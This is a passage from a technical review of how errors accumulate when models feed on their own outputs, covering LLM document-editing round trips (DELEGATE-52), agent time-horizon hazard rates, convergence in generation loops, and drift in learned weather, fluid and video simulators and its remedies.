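A large effect in a planted-error experiment can mean a small one in practice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model errs in 1% of turns after a clean history and in 21% when half of its earlier answers are wrong. If the harm is proportional to the share of errors, then

error rate = 0.01 + 0.4 × share of errors in the history

In a long unedited run, the share of errors in the history approaches the model's error rate, and the two become equal at about 1.7%. Self-conditioning would then add less than one error per 100 turns. The result would be much worse if the first few errors caused most of the harm. If each one-point rise in the share of errors raised the error rate by more than one point when errors were still rare, mistakes would multiply until the effect levelled off. To predict real runs, experiments need to measure accuracy after histories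 with as few errors as models actually produce, not only after heavily corrupted ones.

Planted errors may also be easier to notice than a model's own. Wrong totals chosen at random are unrelated to what the model finds difficult, while a real mistake often comes from a gap in knowledge that also keeps the model from detecting it. When Tsui put real model errors in the user's message, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8% of them. The 64.5% blind spot shows that models can leave errors uncorrected that they are able to fix, but most of their real errors may be ones they can't fix.

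In both the running-sum and ledger tasks, a mistake changes only the text. An agent that deletes the wrong file or buys the wrong product also changes its later inputs, and clearing its history won't undo that. An agent may also have several acceptable next actions, which makes it hard to say which steps were errors.

Sinha and colleagues looked for self-conditioning in annotated records of failed agent runs. They estimate that it resembles the pattern in about 20% of failures on GAIA (general assistant tasks), 33% on WebShop (a simulated online store), and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text-based world). They counted cases in which an agent kept repeating an earlier mistake, but an agent may also repeat a failed action because it can't find a better one. Restarting those runs just before the repetition, with the earlier mistakes removed from the history, would show how many of the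 repetitions those mistakes had caused.

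## Long chains of language-model calls measured from start to end

Experiments with planted errors can't measure how many mistakes a model makes on its own, or how much those mistakes damage the final output of a long job. Measuring that requires a correct result to compare with the output, which nobody has for most long jobs.

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) avoids this problem by using reversible edits. In its benchmark, DELEGATE-52, a model edits a document and then undoes the edit in a separate call. For example, it splits a non-profit's ledger into one file for each type of expense, then merges the files back into one ledger in date order. A perfect model would return the original document, so a program can measure the damage by comparing the result with the original. A full run has ten of these round trips on the same document, or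 20 calls.

The documents come from 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography, music notation and cookery. Each field has its own program that scores content and ignores harmless changes in form. The score drops if a model changes 200 g of butter in a recipe to 800 g, but not if it writes the amount as 0.2 kg.

Every call starts a new session, so only the document passes from one call to the next. Unlike in the running-sum test, the model can't see its earlier answers and imitate them, but it does have to work on a document that carries any damage from its earlier edits. The instructions come from outside the chain and don't repeat the document's contents, so if the model drops a ledger entry, nothing later in the run supplies it again.

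The 19 models lost half of the content on average. The best three, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4, lost about 25%. In every model, more than 80% of the loss came from drops of at least 10 points in a single round trip. Weak models mainly deleted content, while the strongest mainly kept it but introduced errors, which a user is less likely to notice.

Python was the main exception. Laban and colleagues call a model "ready" for a field if it still scores at least 98 out of 100 after 20 calls. Of the 19 models, 17 were ready for Python, but even Gemini 3.1 Pro was ready for only 11 of the 52 fields. Models generally did better on repetitive, highly structured documents than on ordinary prose. Developers can also check code automatically, which makes it easy to train on. But because each field has a different scoring program, small differences in score between fields mean little.

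A high score after one round trip did not guarantee a high score after ten. GPT 5 fell from 91.5 to 48.3, and Kimi K2.5 fell from 91.1 to 64.1. A short test is still useful for a rough ranking, since the same five models scored highest after one round trip and after ten.

### Tools, replies and newer evidence

In the main experiment, the models had to write out the whole edited document, so they could damage parts unrelated to the edit. Laban and colleagues therefore gave four GPT models tools for reading files, writing files and running code. The tools lowered the final scores by about 6 points on average. GPT 5.4 ended at 68.3 with tools and 71.5 without.

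The models often used the tools to write files out by hand. GPT 5.1 did this in 81% of its edits and GPT 5.4 in 49%. They also processed two to five times as much input. Better tools might let a model change one passage and leave the rest of the file untouched, so the result doesn't show that tools in general are useless.

After the paper attracted attention, Microsoft Research's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) made a similar point, describing the benchmark as a stress test and its tools as simpler than those in commercial products, which can add verification and human oversight. This is a reasonable limit on what the study shows, but the reply includes no measurements of such products on the same task.

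Some evidence suggests that better tools alone don't solve the problem. *DocOps* (2026), a later benchmark of agents that edit office documents, found that the agents often lost track of the document as a whole while making edits that looked right locally. For instance, they changed the order of sheets or slides, or broke formulas and validation rules. The agents often reread their work, but these general checks missed the specific things that had to stay the same.

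These scores go out of date quickly. OpenAI's models rose from 14.7 for a November 2024 version of GPT 4o to 71.5 for GPT 5.4, from March 2026. Newer models may well lose less, but the question of how losses add up over a run remains.

### Does the damage come at a constant rate?

Suppose a model loses the same share of the remaining content on every round trip. If its score after one round trip is s, written as a fraction, its score after n will be s^n. Here is how that prediction compares with the actual scores:

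| Model | After 1 round trip | Predicted after 5 | Actual after 5 | Predicted after 10 | Actual after 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 85 | 86.6 | 72 | 80.9 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 74 | 79.5 | 55 | 73.1 |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 75 | 79.4 | 56 | 71.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 63 | 73.3 | 39 | 64.1 |
| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 64 | 62.1 | 41 | 48.3 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 82.4 | 38 | 46.1 | 14 | 35.5 |

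All six models finish above the prediction. Their total loss is also smaller than ten times the loss from the first round trip. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, loses 19 points rather than 32. Laban and colleagues describe the errors as compounding, but the errors only accumulate, since compounding in the strict sense would make the total larger than the sum of the single-step losses. They also say that the effect of a longer document "snowballs", but it does not compound either. With GPT 5.4, each extra 1,000 tokens lowered the score by about 0.7 points after one round trip and 3.6 after ten, whereas simple addition would give 7.

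A mix of easy and hard documents can produce the same curve even if models never recover from their mistakes or get more careful as they go. Suppose GPT 5.4 never damages two thirds of the documents, and destroys 17.1% of what remains of the others on every round trip. The average score would then be 94.3 after one round trip, 79.7 after five and 71.8 after ten, almost exactly as observed. Each document decays at a constant rate, but the average falls more slowly over time because the fragile documents soon have little content left to lose.

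In single round trips with GPT 5.2, the average score was 97.3 for science and engineering documents and 89.9 for everyday ones such as recipes.

Another possible explanation for the slowdown is that the later edits are often repeats. Each document came with only five to ten different edits, so a model could be repeating edits from the sixth round trip onwards. When Laban and colleagues had GPT 5.4 repeat a single edit and its inverse ten times, its score fell only from 94.0 to 87.1. With varied edits on the same documents, it fell from 94.7 to 66.9. Repetition must account for some of the slowdown, but not for the slowdown in the first five round trips, when every edit was new.

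Recovery is harder to rule out, but another of the study's measurements helps. Laban and colleagues counted the runs that had lost 10 points or more in at least one round trip. A run stays in this count even if the model later repairs the damage. With GPT 5.4, 13.9% of runs had such a loss in the first round trip. At a constant rate, 53% would have had one after five, but the actual figure was 42.5%. A mix of easier and harder documents can explain this gap, but repeated edits and the repair of large errors can't. A document may also become easier for a model to handle once the model has rewritten it in its own way. Running the full sequence many times on each document would help distinguish these two explanations, because if some documents are harder, the same ones should fail early each time.

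A mix of documents that each lose content at a constant rate can't fully explain the results, because the overall loss rate of such a mix can only fall. GPT 5 lost 8.5% of the content in the first round trip, then 11.6% of the remainder in the second and 11.5% in the third. Perhaps damaged documents were harder for GPT 5 to edit, or perhaps the harder edits came later. The two-group example also doesn't fit very long runs. It levels off at 67 points, but GPT 5.4 was down to 58.7 after 50 round trips in an extended test, so even the sturdier documents presumably suffer some damage.

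### The half-life of an agent

The same problem arises in a well-known analysis of AI agents, which has less data to resolve it. The research organisation METR tests agents on tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity, machine learning and general reasoning, and measures each task's length by how long a human takes to complete it. An agent's "time horizon" is the task length at which it succeeds half of the time, so the horizon is measured in minutes of human work rather than steps of a loop.

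Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each human minute of work. If its time horizon is h, its probability of finishing a task of length t is

success = 0.5^(t/h)

This makes the time horizon h a half-life, so doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of 59 minutes, so the formula predicts 80% success on 19-minute tasks, compared with METR's estimate of 15 minutes. For 99% success, tasks would have to take less than a minute.

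This is the formula (1 − e)^n again, with minutes in place of tokens. Ord took the good fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. According to a footnote in the paper, however, if some tasks are harder per minute than others, the failure rate will appear to fall with length even if it is constant within every task.

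In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate. A reanalysis of METR's data had used a more flexible curve, called a Weibull curve:

success = exp(−(t/s)^k)

Here s sets the time scale and k sets the shape. The failure rate is constant if k = 1, falls as the task goes on if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. The estimates of k were below 1 for every model, typically about 0.6, and about 0.37 for people.

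The difference matters most for people who need high reliability. If an agent succeeds half of the time on one-hour tasks, k = 1 gives 99% success on tasks of about 52 seconds, but k = 0.6 gives it only on tasks of 3 seconds. METR's curve fits the data about as well as the Weibull curve and allows tasks 20 times as long at 99% success. Ord concludes that nobody knows which curve is right at that level.

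The conclusion that the failure rate falls during a task has a more basic weakness, the one noted in Ord's footnote. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that any Weibull curve with k below 1 could come from tasks that each have a constant failure rate, as long as the rates differ enough between tasks. In one simulation with constant rates, the fitted k was 0.53. A curve with k below 1 is even compatible with failure rates that rise within every task. Testing more tasks would make the curve more precise but would not remove this ambiguity.

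We can estimate how much tasks differ in difficulty by running each one more than once and checking how often the attempts agree. Suppose an agent succeeds on half of all one-hour tasks. If the tasks are equally hard, two independent attempts at the same task both succeed 25% of the time. If the agent always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest, both attempts succeed 50% of the time.

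Zhao infers how the failure rate changes within a task by comparing two short runs with one long one. At a constant failure rate, the chance that two separate one-hour runs both succeed equals the chance that a single two-hour run succeeds. If the rate falls during a task, the second hour of the long run is safer than the first, so the long run is more likely to succeed than the pair. If the rate rises, the pair is more likely to succeed.

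In METR's first public data release, all five of the strongest models were more likely to succeed in both of two attempts at a one-hour task than in one attempt at a two-hour task. By Zhao's median estimate for these models, both one-hour attempts succeed about as often as one attempt at a 79-minute task. If the failure rate were constant, that single task would be 120 minutes long. Taken at face value, this is evidence against a falling failure rate and for one that rises during at least part of a task.

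The results for the newer release are less clear. Nine of the ten strongest models showed the same pattern with all the tasks included, but none showed it clearly with only the tasks that METR had timed people on. The method also assumes that attempts at the same task are independent. If a server problem makes several attempts fail together, the tasks will look more different from each other than they are, and the failure rate will seem to rise. Zhao partly deals with this by comparing attempts made at different times, and the result for the first release holds up.

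An apparent rise doesn't necessarily mean that agents' errors compound, either. METR doesn't test the same task at several lengths, so Zhao has to assume that a two-hour task is like a one-hour task that continues for another hour. The data would look the same if two-hour tasks were more than twice as hard for an agent, perhaps because they require ideas that short tasks don't. Zhao suggests stopping the same task at several points, running each version repeatedly and planting errors in some of the runs. METR's data show that agents fail more often on longer tasks, but without such an experiment we can't tell whether their own earlier mistakes are the reason.

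### Chains that settle into a pattern

Some chains change quickly at first and then much more slowly. When GPT 5.4 repeatedly made the same edit and then its inverse, its score fell 6 points in the first round trip and another 7 over the next nine. Laban and colleagues suggest that the model settles into a stable but imperfect cycle.

Something similar happened with pictures. Nine image models edited photographs and then reversed the edits, for example by giving trees autumn colours and then making them green again. After 20 calls, the scores were between 11 and 30, but several models had reached that range much earlier. Gemini 3 Pro Image scored 28.5 after eight calls and 30.0 after 20. A flat score can mean that the picture has stopped changing, or that it is still changing but can't get much less like the original. To tell which, we have to compare successive pictures, and also compare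 chains that started from different pictures.

In *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025) ran 700 chains of 100 rounds each, starting from a wide range of prompts. In each round, one model drew a picture from a caption and another described the picture, and that description became the next caption. The chains ended in just 12 kinds of picture, such as lighthouses and city scenes at night.

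Chains of retold text also converge. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024), Perez, Kovač and colleagues had language models repeatedly rephrase a text, continue it or write something inspired by it. The texts became more alike in properties such as tone, especially when the instructions left the model more freedom. The result of a single retelling was a poor predictor of the text at the end of a chain.

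Convergence of this kind is a form of stability, since the effect of a different starting point dies away. This is useful for a robot arm that should return to its path, but harmful for a document, because the differences between starting points are the content. A model that retells every story as the same story is stable but has lost what distinguished the originals.

Two models in conversation can converge too. For its Claude 4 system card (2025), a report on the models' safety and behavior, Anthropic let two copies of Claude Opus 4 talk to each other with few or no instructions. In 90 to 100% of the conversations, they soon turned to consciousness and their own existence. By 30 turns, most had moved on to cosmic unity, often with expressions of gratitude, emoji or empty messages. Anthropic reported that it had not intentionally trained the model to do this. The pattern also appeared within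 50 turns in about 13% of automated tests in which the model had a specific task or role.

Such a conversation could keep drifting in one direction because both speakers have the same preferences, so neither corrects the other, and each reply makes a similar one more probable. The teacher and student in Cohen and colleagues' experiment fell silent in a similar way. This feedback explains why a conversation settles on one subject, but not why that subject is consciousness instead of football. The cause could be the text the model learned from, its later training as a friendly assistant, or the opening prompt. Pairing different models, or changing the subject halfway through, would narrow down the cause.

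Drift in these chains may not always take a model out of its training distribution. Lighthouses and city lights are among the most ordinary pictures an image model could produce, so the captioning loop seems to drift towards familiar images. Both models may handle the loop's later inputs very well, even though nothing of the original picture is left.

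## Experiments with learned simulators of weather, fluids and video

Learned simulators of physical systems give the cleanest measurements of drift, because researchers know the right answer at every step. They can start a model and a conventional solver from the same state and compare the results. For weather, they compare the model's forecast with what actually happened. They can also restart the model from the true state partway through, which separates the difficulty of predicting from that point from the harm done by earlier errors. A generated video has no single right continuation, so researchers mostly score how good it looks.

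### Chaos and drift

Even a perfect model can produce a bad forecast if its starting data are slightly wrong. Suppose a system repeatedly doubles a number between 0 and 1 and keeps only the part after the decimal point. If two runs start a millionth apart and both follow the rule exactly, the gap between them doubles at every step, and after 20 steps it is as wide as the range allows. Measuring the starting number ten times more accurately would delay this by only three or four steps. Systems that magnify small differences in this way, including the weather, are called chaotic.

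Chaos affects when each state occurs, but not what kinds of state occur. In the toy system, both runs typically keep visiting every part of the range equally often. A perfect weather simulator would likewise eventually produce realistic storms on the wrong dates. A model that drifts out of its training distribution instead produces states that the real system rarely or never reaches. Researchers can distinguish chaos from drift by comparing a large collection of predicted states with a large collection of real ones, ignoring the dates.

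Average error is a poor guide here. Once the two toy runs are unrelated, they differ by 1/3 on average, while always forecasting 0.5 gives an average error of only 1/4. The constant forecast therefore scores better than a perfect copy of the rule that started from a slightly wrong number. Training a model to minimize average error thus favors blurry long-range forecasts, and a fall in error may only mean that the forecasts have become blurrier.

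We also can't split a forecast error into a part due to chaos and a part due to the model. In Cai and Lin's error equation, the atmosphere magnifies the model's earlier errors, so the two effects multiply. An experiment can still show how much of the error disappears when the model improves.

### One-step error and long-run error

In *Towards Infinitely Long Neural Simulations*, Liu, Zanna and Bruna (2026) define two kinds of error for a model of a system that moves between states at random. One-step error measures how far the model's probabilities for the next state are from the true ones, averaged over the states the real system visits. Long-run error measures how much the model and the real system differ in how often they visit each state when both run indefinitely.

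In an invented example, every day is either calm or stormy, and the weather has a 1% chance of changing from one day to the next. The table compares three models of this climate and gives both errors as differences in probability.

| | Calm turns stormy | Stormy turns calm | Share of stormy days | One-step error | Long-run error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True climate | 1% | 1% | 50% | | |
| Model A | 1% | 3% | 25% | 0.01 | 0.25 |
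| Model B | 2% | 2% | 50% | 0.01 | 0 |
| Model C | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.49 | 0 |

One-step error is not enough to judge a model. Models A and B have the same one-step error, but A produces half as many stormy days as it should, while B produces the right number. The long-run error in the number of stormy days is not enough either, since B's storms last only half as long as real ones. Model C predicts each day's weather by a coin toss. It can never drift because its predictions don't depend on its previous output, but for the same reason it is useless for forecasting tomorrow.

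Liu and colleagues argue that learned simulators have to compromise between these extremes. A model that relies on every detail of the previous state predicts best when that state is real, but in a rollout some of those details are the model's own errors. Adding random noise to the previous state forces the model to rely less on details and more on what states are typical. A little noise makes it slightly less accurate but more robust, and enough noise turns it into model C. The compromise applies only to imperfect models, because a perfect one would have neither kind of error.

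Liu and colleagues train a network to estimate how much noise to add during the rollout, whereas most methods fix the amount in advance. A fast ordinary model proposes the next state, and the network estimates how noisy the previous and proposed states look. The method adds that much random noise to each state, and the network then removes it, first from the previous state and then from the proposed one.

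They tested this on a simulated two-dimensional stirred flow, which they ran for 15,000 steps from 20 starting states, and on a two-layer model of ocean and atmosphere currents, which they ran for 20,000 steps from five. Their method kept both flows realistic, while ordinary models drifted away. In one test, an ordinary model's curve lay on top of the true one for the first 250 steps, but by step 30,000 the model's values had grown too large for the computer to represent.

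The evidence that long runs stay realistic is visual. Liu and colleagues plot how the flow's energy divides between large and small swirls, and say that no good numerical measure yet exists for such long runs. Their method can return the fluid to a plausible state, but it can't recover the true trajectory because no new information enters the loop. A plausible state may be enough for studying a climate, but not for forecasting the weather on a particular day.

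### Seven-day weather forecasts

Cai and Lin adapted Aurora, a large weather model from Microsoft, to three regions and ran it in one-hour steps for seven days. They measured both forecast error and distance from real weather. Chaos alone would not increase this distance. Around Taiwan, about half of the week's rise in distance came in the first four days.

Error and distance rise together, but this doesn't show whether each increases the other. The published comparison also pairs the original model's distance at seven days with the fine-tuned model's errors.

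In a second, more direct test, Cai and Lin had the model predict a distant time in a single pass, without feeding anything back. Its error grew much more slowly than in the rollout, which they attribute to errors passing from step to step in the rollout. But a single-pass forecast can also score well by blurring together the possible outcomes, so the difference probably overstates the harm done by feeding outputs back.

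The most useful evidence comes from their remedy, further training on the model's own one-step predictions. The table compares this with other kinds of further training, giving the average error in temperature two metres above the ground, in degrees, and the distance from real states, both after seven days.

| Further training | Error, Taiwan | Distance, Taiwan | Error, Europe | Distance, Europe |
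|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.03 | 1.105 | 5.25 | 2.741 |
| Random noise on inputs | 2.69 | 0.886 | 5.07 | 2.456 |
| Multi-step rollouts | 2.90 | 0.838 | 4.83 | 1.509 |
| Stored states from earlier rollouts | 2.73 | 0.790 | 4.57 | 1.159 |
| Own one-step predictions | 2.61 | 0.737 | 4.76 | 1.233 |

Training on one-step predictions worked best around Taiwan, and training on stored states worked best in Europe. Both methods lowered both measures. The forecasts probably didn't just become blurrier, since blurred maps should look less like real weather. Part of the original error also came from the model, since no change in training could remove a limit set by chaos.

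In Europe, training on one-step predictions cut the distance from real states by 55% but the temperature error by only 9%. In North America, the figures were 55% and 12%. This suggests that most of the seven-day error has causes other than drift. One is chaos. Another is missing information, because each model covers a single region and some of the weather that arrives within a week starts outside it.

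Longer rollouts helped less than single steps, possibly because of the flaw in scheduled sampling, where the target stays the same when the input changes. After one hour, the model's prediction is still close enough to the truth that the real next state is the right target. After many hours, the predicted weather may have diverged from the real weather, and training then pushes the model to return to a real state that no longer follows from its input.

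Cai and Lin also tried to remove the difference between real and predicted states by training the model against a second network that penalized unrealistic outputs. Around Taiwan, the temperature error stayed at 3.03 degrees and the distance rose slightly, to 1.173. Training the model to handle imperfect inputs was evidently more effective.

Fine-tuning can't fix a model that has failed completely. Cai and Lin trained a second design, Pangu-Weather, from scratch on regional data, and its surface temperature forecasts were off by 29.4 degrees after seven days. The same fine-tuning reduced this error only to 27.9 degrees, although it more than halved the temperature error higher in the atmosphere.

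### The right flow at the wrong time

When air or water flows past a cylinder, whirlpools can break away from alternate sides in a regular cycle. Samanta and Behera (2026), in *Autoregressive rollout error in latent-space reduced-order models of bluff-body wakes*, trained networks to continue such flows and then examined the makeup of the errors. One network compressed each picture of the flow from 24,576 numbers to four or eight. Another was trained with teacher forcing to predict the next compressed picture from the last 20, and then ran on its own outputs for about 530 steps, or 30 cycles.

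In four representative runs, timing errors accounted for 97 to 98% of the variance in the rollout error, while the size of the oscillation was correct to within 0.15%. The networks had learned the cycle almost perfectly but moved through it slightly too fast or too slowly, so their predictions gradually fell out of step with the flow, which Samanta and Behera call phase drift.

If the true oscillation has amplitude A and the prediction is out of step by an angle φ, the largest error in a cycle is

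2A × sin(φ/2)

Over a whole rollout, φ reached 0.02 to 0.03 radians, less than a hundredth of a cycle, which gives an error of 2 to 3% of the amplitude. At the measured rate, φ would take thousands of cycles to reach half a cycle. The error would then be twice the amplitude, but every predicted state would still be an ordinary one. Phase error can therefore grow without the predictions drifting out of the training distribution, and a check for implausible states would not detect it.

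A timing error corresponds to a = 1 in the equation from the worked illustration. A disturbance that pushes the flow off its cycle fades, but nothing returns the flow to the right point on the cycle. Each step adds a small slip in the same direction, so the error grows steadily instead of exponentially.

One-step accuracy did not predict how much error would build up over a rollout. Samanta and Behera trained 40 networks on the same data, changing only the random starting values of their parameters. All had a one-step error of about one millionth. By the end of the rollout, their error had grown by a factor of 5.7 on average, with a standard deviation of 4.0. None of the five properties they examined, including one-step error, clearly correlated with this growth. With 40 networks, they could rule out strong correlations but not weak ones.

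Adding random noise to the inputs during training did not help either. The error grew by a factor of six to eight at all four noise levels, including zero. This makes sense if noise mainly trains a network to return to the cycle, because a network with a timing error is already on it.

A period of outside correction does help. Samanta and Behera compared the prediction with the true flow for 150 steps, fitted a straight line to the slip, and subtracted the same rate of slip from the rest of the prediction. This removed 41 to 71% of the later error, averaged over all the networks in each test case. The benefit lasted after the comparison ended because the error was systematic. A comparison of only 25 steps was too short, and the resulting correction more than tripled the later error.

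They applied the correction only to the finished prediction. Feeding corrected values back into the network made its predictions much worse, apparently because such inputs differed from those it had trained on. Even accurate outside information can therefore make a model's predictions worse if it is fed in a form unlike the training inputs.

These flows are so regular that repeating the last observed cycle often predicts them well. For a square cylinder, repetition was more accurate than the whole corrected model. When Samanta and Behera slowly varied the speed of the incoming flow, repetition gave 31 times the error of the uncorrected network, while the phase correction still removed about half of the error. The results cover two-dimensional flows with a clear repeating cycle. The method failed on a more irregular flow, and in a test with 16 numbers instead of four, the steady slip disappeared,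 leaving little to correct.

Esmail, Russell and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Autoregressive Sequence Models Forecast Physical Wavefields?*, describe a similar error in forecasts of simulated earthquake recordings. The overall shape looks right, but the individual waves move out of step and, in the worst cases, are upside down. One of their training penalties compares only the strength of each frequency, so it gives an inverted wave the same score as a correct one. Most of the improvement came from training the model to predict four pieces of the signal at once instead of one.

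### What drift looks like in video

A video diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in stages until a picture emerges. To make long videos, recent models generate a few frames at a time and use earlier frames as context. They usually train on clips of about five seconds, but users may want videos that last minutes.

*BAgger* (Po, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes the common symptoms of drift in generated video, which are overly strong colours, loss of fine detail, and movement that fades until the picture is nearly still. *LongForcing* (2026) measures the shift in the compressed representation that its models use for video. The shift keeps growing beyond the length of the training clips, and its directions are consistent across 20 videos, so the errors add up instead of partly cancelling as random ones would.

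Po and colleagues measure drift by scoring image quality automatically and subtracting the average for the whole video from the average for its first fifth. This understates the total decline, because the whole-video average includes the good frames at the start. If quality falls steadily, the difference is only 40% of the fall from the first frame to the last, so the 7.34 points their basic model lost over 50 seconds would correspond to a total fall of about 18 points.

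### Adding noise to the history

One simple remedy is to train the model on imperfect histories by adding noise to the context frames. Diffusion Forcing adds a separate random amount of noise to each frame in a training clip. The model learns to continue from histories that range from clean to almost unrecognizable, so a slightly faulty frame should affect its predictions less.

Po and colleagues used this method for their basic model, and it still drifted. They also added a small amount of noise to the context while generating 50-second videos. The main subject stayed slightly more consistent, but the loss of image quality rose from 7.34 to 12.27. They did not include a model trained without noise, so their results don't show how much training with noise helped.

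Random noise has also had mixed results in physical simulators. In the weather experiments, it reduced the seven-day surface temperature error by 11% around Taiwan but by only 3% in Europe, where it worsened temperature forecasts at higher altitudes. It had no useful effect in the cylinder flows. A likely reason is that random noise disturbs an input in every direction, while a model's own errors go in a few particular directions, so training on grainy images, for example, may not prepare a model for oversaturated ones.

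### Training on self-generated histories

Self Forcing, a method from 2025, trains a video model on its own errors. The model generates a short clip, producing each frame from its own earlier frames, as it will in use. A teacher model that processes the whole clip at once then provides a training signal that makes the video model's clips more like the teacher's own. This signal depends on the clip as a whole and does not require it to match a particular recording, so the method avoids the flaw in scheduled sampling.

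According to *LongForcing*, Self Forcing scores 83.74 out of 100 on a standard test with 5-second videos and 81.49 on a version with 30-second videos. In the longer comparison by Po and colleagues, Self Forcing had better frame quality than their own method (64.81 against 59.38) but worse motion (73.93 against 87.59), and its later frames became almost static. They blame the training objective, which favours the teacher's most typical outputs over its full variety. Less can go wrong in an almost motionless video, so a high score for individual frames can hide this kind of failure.

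*Seq-Flow* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared diffusion models that forecast one step at a time, with and without training on their own outputs. Its score is lower when forecasts are accurate and suitably spread out. Over ten steps, this training reduced the score from 0.0589 to 0.0143 for a simulated one-dimensional fluid, from 0.0150 to 0.0031 for a measured flow, and from 0.363 to 0.055 for the intensity of a particle beam.

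The method made results worse on a random walk that moves up or down by about 1 at every step, where the distance from the true distribution rose from 1.270 to 2.765 over five steps. Huang and colleagues don't explain this. If the training used recorded paths as targets, the model may have learned to jump back to the recorded path when its own first step had gone the other way.

A third model predicted all ten steps at once and did about as well as the one trained on its own outputs. Predicting every step at once may therefore be as effective as training a model on its own outputs when there are few steps and their number is known in advance.

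Seq-Flow starts each forecast from the previous one and receives a new observation with every update. Huang and colleagues trained it on at most four of its own updates in a row, and it stayed accurate for more than 400. Errors built up when they left out either the training on its own forecasts or the noise they added to each reused forecast. Because Seq-Flow kept receiving observations, the result doesn't show that training on four steps is enough for a 400-step rollout without them.

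Many simulators now include some training of this kind, which makes its contribution hard to isolate. For example, Zhou, Yousefpour and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, train a model of collapsing columns of grain, using the model's own rollouts in the last stage of training. The model's position errors over long rollouts are 31 to 62% lower than those of two older designs, but it also represents contacts between grains differently.

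### Reversed rollouts

Ideally, a video model would learn from examples of a degraded picture becoming a good one. In DAgger, an expert supplies such corrections, but nobody can draw the frames that would gradually repair an oversaturated video. Po and colleagues get them by playing the model's own failures backwards:

1. Start from real frames and let the model generate the rest of a five-second clip, which gets slightly worse as it goes on.
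2. Reverse the clip, so that it starts with degraded frames and ends with real ones.
3. Change the caption to say that the video runs in reverse.
4. Add 27,000 such clips to the 55,000 real ones and train a new model on the whole collection.
5. Repeat with the new model.

In the reversed clips, the model trains to predict only the last three of seven groups of frames. The first four, which are the most degraded, serve as context, so the model doesn't learn to produce them. Of the other three, the last is real and the first two come from early in the original rollout, when the frames were only slightly degraded.

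Po and colleagues tested each round on 50-second videos, ten times the length of the training clips.

| Model | Loss of image quality | Loss of aesthetic quality | Amount of motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real clips only | 7.34 | 5.12 | 81.25 |
| After round 1 | 11.83 | 4.84 | 61.72 |
| After round 2 | 5.92 | 3.79 | 80.47 |
| After round 3 | 3.57 | 3.29 | 76.56 |

Three rounds halved the loss of image quality with only a modest loss of motion. The first round did harm, because the model overcorrected and produced washed-out colours. The process is worth repeating because correcting one error creates a model with different errors, which the old examples don't cover. Po and colleagues still see drift in very long videos.

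The method assumes that a reversed video is still plausible. This assumption works for a person walking, and the changed caption helps the model distinguish the two directions. It is less convincing for smoke gathering back into a chimney, and it would probably be a mistake in a weather simulator, where the model also has to learn the direction of time.

### Why short training clips miss late failures

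Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1% of a model's videos go wrong within five seconds and 60% within 20. Training that examines only the first five seconds can respond to the 1%, but it never encounters the other 59%. A developer could make the model perfect on every training clip without preventing any of the later failures. *LongForcing* states this as an equation, in which H₁ and H₂ are a shorter and a longer horizon:

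P(failure by H₂) − P(failure by H₁) = P(first failure after H₁ and by H₂)

Taking short windows from late in a long video exposes the late failures but can still miss slow changes. *LongForcing* proves that two models can match on every short window and yet never produce the same long sequence.

Every short window of a sequence can look normal even when the whole sequence is wrong. For example, model A could generate three coin tosses by picking uniformly from the four sequences with an even number of heads, while model B does the same with an odd number. Any two neighbouring tosses are uniformly random in both, so someone who sees only two at a time can't tell the models apart, even though they never produce the same three-toss sequence. Similarly, a coat in a video could change from red to blue so gradually that every five-second window looks normal.

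*LongForcing* therefore has the model generate about 20 seconds of video from its own frames and uses a teacher that can evaluate all 20 seconds together. Otherwise the training resembles Self Forcing, and generating a video takes no more computation than before. The experiments compare four training lengths, each with its own teacher. In the table, the middle column gives an overall quality score for videos made from text, and the last column scores how well a simulated world follows a user's movement commands.

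| Length of training rollout | Quality score, 30-second videos | Action score, 60-second runs |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds (81 frames) | 81.87 | 64.39 |
| 10 seconds (161 frames) | 78.02 | 56.16 |
| 15 seconds (241 frames) | 79.18 | 83.39 |
| 20 seconds (321 frames) | 82.83 | 88.26 |

The longest setting was best in both tests, but ten seconds was worse than five, which suggests that rollout length is not the only factor. The teachers may differ in quality, and a longer rollout also gives the model a harder task to learn. Repeating the comparison with several teachers at each length would show how much of the variation is due to chance.

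The largest improvement was in drift. In videos made from text, the average drift score at 59 seconds fell from 67.46 with 5-second training to 31.91 with 20-second training, and the gap widened as the videos went on. Twenty human evaluators made 400 comparisons in total. They preferred the 20-second version in 72% of them and the 5-second version in 16%, and the rest were ties.

The theory in *LongForcing* gives a guarantee only within the training length. Within that length, Pinsker's inequality again limits how much the model's chance of failure can exceed the teacher's, and the limit depends on how closely the model matches the teacher. Beyond that length, the outcome depends on how often good video turns bad and how often bad video recovers, as in the two-state chain for text. *LongForcing* does not report either rate.

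It does include snapshots from simulated worlds that ran for up to 24 hours, more than 4,000 times the length of the 20-second training rollouts. It is impressive that the scenes remain recognizable, but snapshots can't show whether the world still responds to commands or whether a street looks the same when the user walks back to it.

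## Whether a model can tell which of its outputs are unreliable

A feedback loop could work despite considerable drift if the model flagged its unreliable outputs, because people or software could check those and trust the rest. Possible signals include the probability the model assigns to an output, a confidence estimate it generates when prompted, and disagreement among models trained on the same data. All of these signals come from the same training as the errors, and there are theoretical reasons to distrust them on unfamiliar inputs.

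### When a guess becomes evidence

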